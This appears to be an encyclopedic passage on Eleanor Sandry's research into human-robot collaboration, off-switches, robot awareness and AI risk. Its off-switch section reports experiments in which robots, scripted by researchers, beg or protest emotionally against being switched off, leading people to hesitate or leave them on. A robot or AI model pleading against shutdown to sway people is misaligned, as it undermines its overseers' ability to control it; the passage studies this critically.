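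Interdependence was already a theme in Sandry's work on disability. In her 2019 chapter "Interdependence in collaboration with robots", she considers care robots and assistive robots for disabled people, including who controls them, what information they collect and how much they cost. She argues that a robot can adapt better to someone's needs if designers accept that people exercise autonomy through their relationships with others, an idea philosophers call relational autonomy. In some cases the robot would support a human carer rather than replace one.

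### Art, play and cars

Sandry's articles on art apply the same idea of partnership to creative work. In *Creative collaborations with machines* (2017), she discusses drawings by an artist and a robotic arm, improvisation by people and robots, and music that a person composed with a set of computer programs. She argues that the creativity comes from the collaboration, so the machine needn't threaten human art. She also argues that people who work directly with a machine are the most likely to value it as a creative other, and that an audience is more likely to agree if it sees the team at work rather than only the result. The claim about audiences would be fairly easy to test by showing some people the finished drawings and others the drawing session.

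Five years later, in *Who or what is creative?*, she returned to the robotic arm and also discussed software that creates text or combines and transforms images. She uses actor-network theory, which treats both people and things as participants that together produce a network's effects. She adds that the particular people and machines in each project also matter. Without this addition, the theory can make it hard to say why one artist gets better work out of a machine than another.

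In an article on a similar theme, *Joyful Encounters*, Sandry and Gwyneth Peaty (2021) argue that time spent playing with video games or robots can be valuable in itself, without a productive outcome. Peaty had presented the work with Sandry at a symposium in Fremantle in 2019. They prefer to call a player and a machine an "assemblage" rather than a "cyborg", because an assemblage is a looser grouping whose members can come together for a game or a piece of music and then separate. They also say that play teaches people about themselves and others, which is in slight tension with their main claim because it is a benefit beyond the play itself.

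With cars, Sandry is more worried about what happens when the partnership weakens. Sandry (2018), in *Automation and human relations with the private vehicle*, uses four relations between people and technology that the philosopher Don Ihde distinguished:

- In an embodiment relation, a driver feels the road through the car almost as if it were part of her body.
- In a hermeneutic relation, she reads the world through an instrument, such as a thermometer that warns of ice.
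- In an alterity relation, she deals with the car as another party, for instance by talking to it.
- In a background relation, the technology works without her noticing it, as central heating does.

Driving an ordinary car keeps a person aware of both the vehicle and the road. In a self-driving car, a person can stop noticing the vehicle, which frees them to rest but makes it hard to take back control at short notice. This is a good argument about cars that hand control back to a driver, but it doesn't apply to fully driverless taxis, whose passengers have nothing to take over.

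Some of her collaborations have little to do with robots. Her 2014 paper with Michele Willson, which came before the book, is about interruptions and the immaterial in how people engage with technology. In 2022 Sandry published an article with L. Webster and Tama Leaver on transmedia storytelling, in which a story extends across several media. The article discusses *Zack Snyder's Justice League* and Marvel's *WandaVision* during the COVID-19 pandemic.

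### Handbook chapters and generative AI

Editors have recently asked Sandry for chapters in two large reference works. *The SAGE handbook of human-machine communication* (2023) includes her chapter on human-machine communication (HMC), "HMC and Theories of Human–Technology Relations". Her earlier article on cars also used the term "human–technology relations" and applied Ihde's theory of them. In the handbook, her chapter follows others that relate the field to human-computer interaction and to research on how computers support cooperative work.

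Her 2024 chapter, "Anthropomorphism and its Discontents", is in the *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher of technology David Gunkel. Gunkel had also edited the journal issue with her 2017 article on creative machines. He placed the new chapter between one on justice that extends beyond humans and one on the moral standing of robots and AI. This setting contrasts with her 2015 article on social robots, in which she put ethics aside.

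Sandry says on her website that she has extended her research to software bots, including generative AI. Her listed publication closest to this topic is the 2022 article on art, which appeared before ChatGPT made text-generating software familiar to most people. Any publications from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

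## What has she said about robot awareness, off-switches and the risks of AI?

Sandry wants robots to seem lively enough for people to treat them as partners, but she also wants people to remember that they can switch a robot off. She doesn't know whether a machine could ever be self-aware. She worries far more about companies and governments that use automated systems carelessly than about a robot uprising.

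Her book chapter *Aliveness and the off-switch in human-robot relations* (2018) discusses three robots: the iCat, a research robot with a cat's face; Jibo, a home robot; and TARS, from the film *Interstellar*. She again ran no experiment of her own, and chose these robots because detailed accounts of how people interacted with them already existed.

### Switching off the iCat

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) reported the iCat experiment in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* Each participant played Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden sequence of colours, for eight minutes with the robot as a teammate. The researchers varied the quality of the robot's suggestions and its manner. An agreeable iCat asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion, while a disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn. Each participant met only one version.

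According to the instruction sheet, the game was meant to develop the robot's personality, and switching the robot off afterwards would erase its memory and personality forever. An experimenter in another room controlled the iCat throughout. When he told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch it off, it immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?", and nobody pressed the participants to go on. The off-switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as the participant turned it, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

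All of them switched the robot off in the end. The researchers measured hesitation from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| Robot's manner | Its suggestions | Participants | Average hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Good | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Agreeable | Poor | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Disagreeable | Good | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Disagreeable | Poor | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Manner and intelligence both made a statistically significant difference, though the effect of intelligence was barely significant (p = 0.048). The groups were small because the researchers had to drop 11 of their 49 recruits, seven of them after a software error repeated the same puzzle. Hesitation also varied widely among the eight people with the agreeable, intelligent robot, so one or two slow participants could have raised that average a good deal. Bartneck and colleagues asked readers to treat the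 results with great care.

They concluded that people perceive an intelligent, agreeable robot as more alive. The delay may also have had other causes. Participants had just heard that the study aimed to build up a personality, so some may have been reluctant to destroy the researchers' work. Others got into an argument. In a radio report on KAZU's website (2013), Bartneck recalled people apologising to the robot and telling it they had to switch it off, but still not doing so.

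Sandry explains the hesitation by separating the ways the iCat communicated. It announced colours aloud and showed them in its ear lights, and this clear information made it seem intelligent when its advice was good. Its politeness made it seem like a teammate. It also tried to persuade people by begging. She notes from the researchers' video that its face and head movements made the distress more convincing, which the paper doesn't mention. She thinks people probably felt that switching it off would be a kind of death, at least for that version of the robot.

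The original figures support this only in part. Participants rated their partnership with the agreeable robot somewhat higher, but not significantly. They enjoyed playing with the less intelligent robot more, yet switched it off sooner, so their hesitation didn't simply reflect how much they liked the robot. Sandry writes that many people hesitated both before and while turning the dial. But turning it took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all the delay came before they started.

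She also asks whether someone who had spent months with a robot, rather than minutes, would leave it behind in a burning house. A home robot's personality would probably be backed up online, but she doubts that a frightened owner would remember this.

### Jibo and TARS

Jibo was created by Cynthia Breazeal, who had earlier built Kismet. It looked rather like a lamp, with a tapered body and a half-spherical head, and its flat screen usually showed a single eye. It couldn't move around the house, but it could sway and turn expressively while it took photographs, read out emails or gave reminders. The company's slogan was "He can't wait to meet you", and its promotional video placed Jibo between a family's possessions and its members before calling it one of the family.

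Sandry finds the aims of Jibo's designers inconsistent. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on the prototype, said the team had never wanted people to consider Jibo a living being. Its slightly mechanical voice was apparently supposed to help prevent this. But the team also made Jibo unpredictable, so that when asked what it had dreamt last night, it gave a different answer each day. Sandry doubts the voice would be enough to counteract this. She also notes that the advertising played down the use of Jibo's face as a touchscreen, possibly because tapping the screen fits badly with the idea of a lively companion.

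She relied on marketing and technical journalism, so her analysis is good evidence of how the company wanted owners to feel about Jibo, but not of how they actually felt.

TARS, her fictional case, is a former military robot made of four tall slabs, and it joins the crew of a space mission. It is sarcastic and has a light it can flash when joking. Early in the film the pilot, Cooper, tells it to lower its humour setting from 100 to 75 per cent. Sandry thinks such moments remind Cooper and the audience that TARS is a machine. When Cooper asks whether it would enter a black hole for the crew, TARS, unlike the pleading iCat, replies that as a robot it has to do anything he says. It then flashes its joke light, so viewers can't be sure whether it could have refused.

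Don Ihde used the term "quasi-other" for a machine that people deal with as another party. Sandry suggests that TARS is better understood as a technological other in its own right, which people should treat differently from a human but still respect as a teammate.

TARS is clearly the sort of robot she prefers, but screenwriters invented both the robot and the crew's reactions to it. Even in the film, the reminders don't work on everyone. Another astronaut, Brand, protests that Cooper can't ask TARS to go into the black hole for them, and he has to tell her that he doesn't need to ask a robot.

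### Robots that seem to die

Sandry concludes that every robot, whatever its shape, should communicate clearly that it is a machine. It shouldn't appear able to die and lose its memories, unless death is part of its purpose, as with the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet. She says such reminders help people remember what a robot can do that a person can't, though designers may fear that they will also weaken people's connection with it.

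She adds that people have a different level and type of obligation to robots than to humans and animals. She doesn't say what that obligation consists of, and the remark doesn't amount to a theory of robot rights. In a post about her earlier book, *Chapter 2 Human-Animal Communication*, Sandry says the book doesn't argue that robots are, or might become, moral agents.

The chapter also mentions a fear, which Sandry attributes to Sherry Turkle and Anne Gerdes, that people who bond with robots may come to value trust and friendship between humans less. Sandry doesn't answer it directly. She recommends reminding people that the robot is a machine, but that might do little for someone who finds friends more demanding than robots. The iCat experiment can't show whether the fear is justified, because nobody measured the participants' relationships with other people.

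In *It was Tragic*, a more recent experiment on the moment of shutdown, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm nodded and leaned over as if interested. The researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they usually do in robots, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before shutting off.

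Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the collapse described it in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Of the 20 who saw the arm fold up, 17 used neutral terms, such as "going to sleep", and three used negative ones. Some of these descriptions may be just figures of speech, since people also say that a phone has died. But several students found the collapse upsetting, and one called it tragic.

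This supports Sandry's view that designers should think about the off-switch, but it also creates difficulties for her. The arm's machinelike form, with no face and no resemblance to a person, did little to stop people from thinking of death. The gentler shutdown also made the robot seem more alive than the collapse did, with average ratings of 3.09 and 2.68 out of 5. Following her advice that a robot shouldn't appear to die may therefore make it harder for people to remember that it is a machine.

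A designer may not be able to keep a robot from dying. Pieraccini said that Jibo "could live forever", because its stored personality could move to a new body, but this depended on a company staying in business to store it. Oberlender and Erel cite research showing that when Jibo and other robots stopped operating, people on Twitter often wrote about it in language similar to that used for human deaths. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues in which a robot protested emotionally at being switched off. Of the 43 people who heard the protest, 13 left the robot on, whereas everyone eventually switched off the iCat.

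Sandry has noticed the same habits in herself. A Haru robot arrived in her office at the end of 2022. On her blog, Zigzaggery, she posted a picture of it switched off and asked whether it was asleep, dead or comatose. She wrote that she talked to it a lot, whether it was on or off. She had trained herself to call robots "it", though in the 2018 chapter she had called both Jibo and TARS "he".

### Awareness and feelings

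Sandry gave her fullest public answers about robot awareness on The Future Of, in an episode dated 16 December 2019. When the host, David Blayney, asked whether robots could become self-aware, she replied "I have no idea" and said she lacked the scientific background to answer.

Sandry said that robots are already aware in a limited sense, because they detect their surroundings and respond to them, but she didn't expect them to become fully conscious soon. She pointed out that people are bad at judging awareness even in one another, and often wrongly assume that someone who is paralysed or cannot speak is unaware. She thought that if robots ever became self-aware, their awareness would be very different from ours, because they have different bodies and nothing like our nervous systems.

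She was much firmer about feelings. She said robots don't have them, "not in any kind of human-like way", though they may behave as if they do. She again gave a physical reason, that robots lack the chemicals that produce feelings in people. This is compatible with her uncertainty about awareness, because she ruled out only humanlike feelings. Philosophers who think feelings depend on how a system works, not on what it is made of, would want a further argument.

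### Greater worries than an uprising

Blayney also asked when people should start worrying about how smart robots were getting. Sandry answered that "they're not really that smart", because they did well at narrow tasks and badly outside them. She ranked a robot takeover among the least important concerns.

Her description of AI was reasonable in 2019 but is now out of date, which clearly weakens one of her reasons for dismissing a takeover. As of December 2026, general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Sandry has extended her research to generative AI since 2019, but she doesn't seem to have publicly revised the remark or said whether she would still rank the risks in the same order.

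Her other worries depend much less on how clever the machines are. She blamed developers for how they program and train the machine, and organisations for using it without human oversight, and thought the machine itself was often not the problem. Her two main examples were simple software, not robots with bodies.

The first was Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that compared welfare records with tax records and automatically demanded money back from people who appeared to have received too much. It often assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, which was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Sandry objected that the government had used a rule-based system for decisions that people needed to make, because the program couldn't take enough detail into account. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

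The other was software that American courts use in sentencing to estimate whether someone will reoffend. She said its racial bias came from the data behind it and showed that the judicial system was already racist: "We were racist first". She thought the software would probably make things worse because it was so rule-based.

These two systems failed in different ways. Better data might reduce the bias in a program that learns from past cases, although past arrests and convictions may themselves reflect discrimination. Robodebt's main fault was a bad assumption that officials had written into the calculation, and better training data would not have corrected it. A person checking each case might have caught either error, but only if they were willing to overrule the computer. Sandry recognised this problem too, saying that people who use a system installed by others often trust it too readily.

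She blamed the media for some of this trust, because they report on machines at their best as if they always worked that well. Her examples included Sophia, a robot with an expressive face and Saudi citizenship, and Google Duplex, which telephoned restaurants and said "um" and "ah" like a person. Google changed Duplex after people objected that they might not know they were talking to a machine. She said she can almost guarantee that a robot won't be working when she visits it in a laboratory.

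She also advised listeners to look at what companies actually do when they say they are developing AI "for good", since they may mostly be making money. She was worried about the power new technologies consume, the minerals in them, and the dangerous conditions in which people mine those minerals.

Sandry thought the popularity of uprising stories in Europe and America showed a deep wish to be in control. She contrasted these regions with Japan, where the robot Astro Boy is a hero and a friend. She had discussed Western and Eastern views of robots before, in an interview published on 21 August 2015 by Robohub, a robotics news site. Cocking (2017) reposted the interview on Irish Tech News as *Robots Podcast. Robots and Communication, with Eleanor Sandry*, which makes it look more recent than it is. Popular stories are fairly weak evidence of how people treat actual robots. Bartneck and colleagues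 had suggested repeating the iCat experiment in an Asian country, which would be a better test.

### Collaboration and shared control

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, by way of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Sandry used this history on *The Future Of* to ask whether it is worth building intelligent machines only to subjugate them. She raised the possibility that someone who treats a machine as a slave might go on to treat people worse. Her main argument against subjugating them, though, was that people who collaborate with an intelligent machine can combine its abilities with their own and do things better and faster.

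She wanted humans to keep oversight of decision-making systems and of weapons, with control shared between people and machines. She didn't explain how to divide that control, which is especially difficult with a weapon that may have to act faster than a person can. She also wanted companies and governments to build ethics into technology from the start, and recommended *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document from the engineers' association IEEE. She thought communities should have a say too, for instance on whether they want self-driving cars on their roads. She called this a good future, but "not necessarily the future that we're heading towards".

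Sandry gave a more philosophical version of the same idea in her 2018 talk on "virtuous human-robot assemblages". She suggests that a robot's agency, its capacity to act, emerges while it works with people. If so, the whole temporary grouping of people and machines needs to be virtuous, not just the robot, and so do the systems and institutions around it.

This is a useful correction to the hope that engineers can make a robot ethical by itself. But if virtue belongs to the whole group, each member can more easily blame the others. Someone who receives a false debt notice needs to know which official can cancel it. Sandry was clearer about this on the podcast, where she held the people who build and use the machines responsible.
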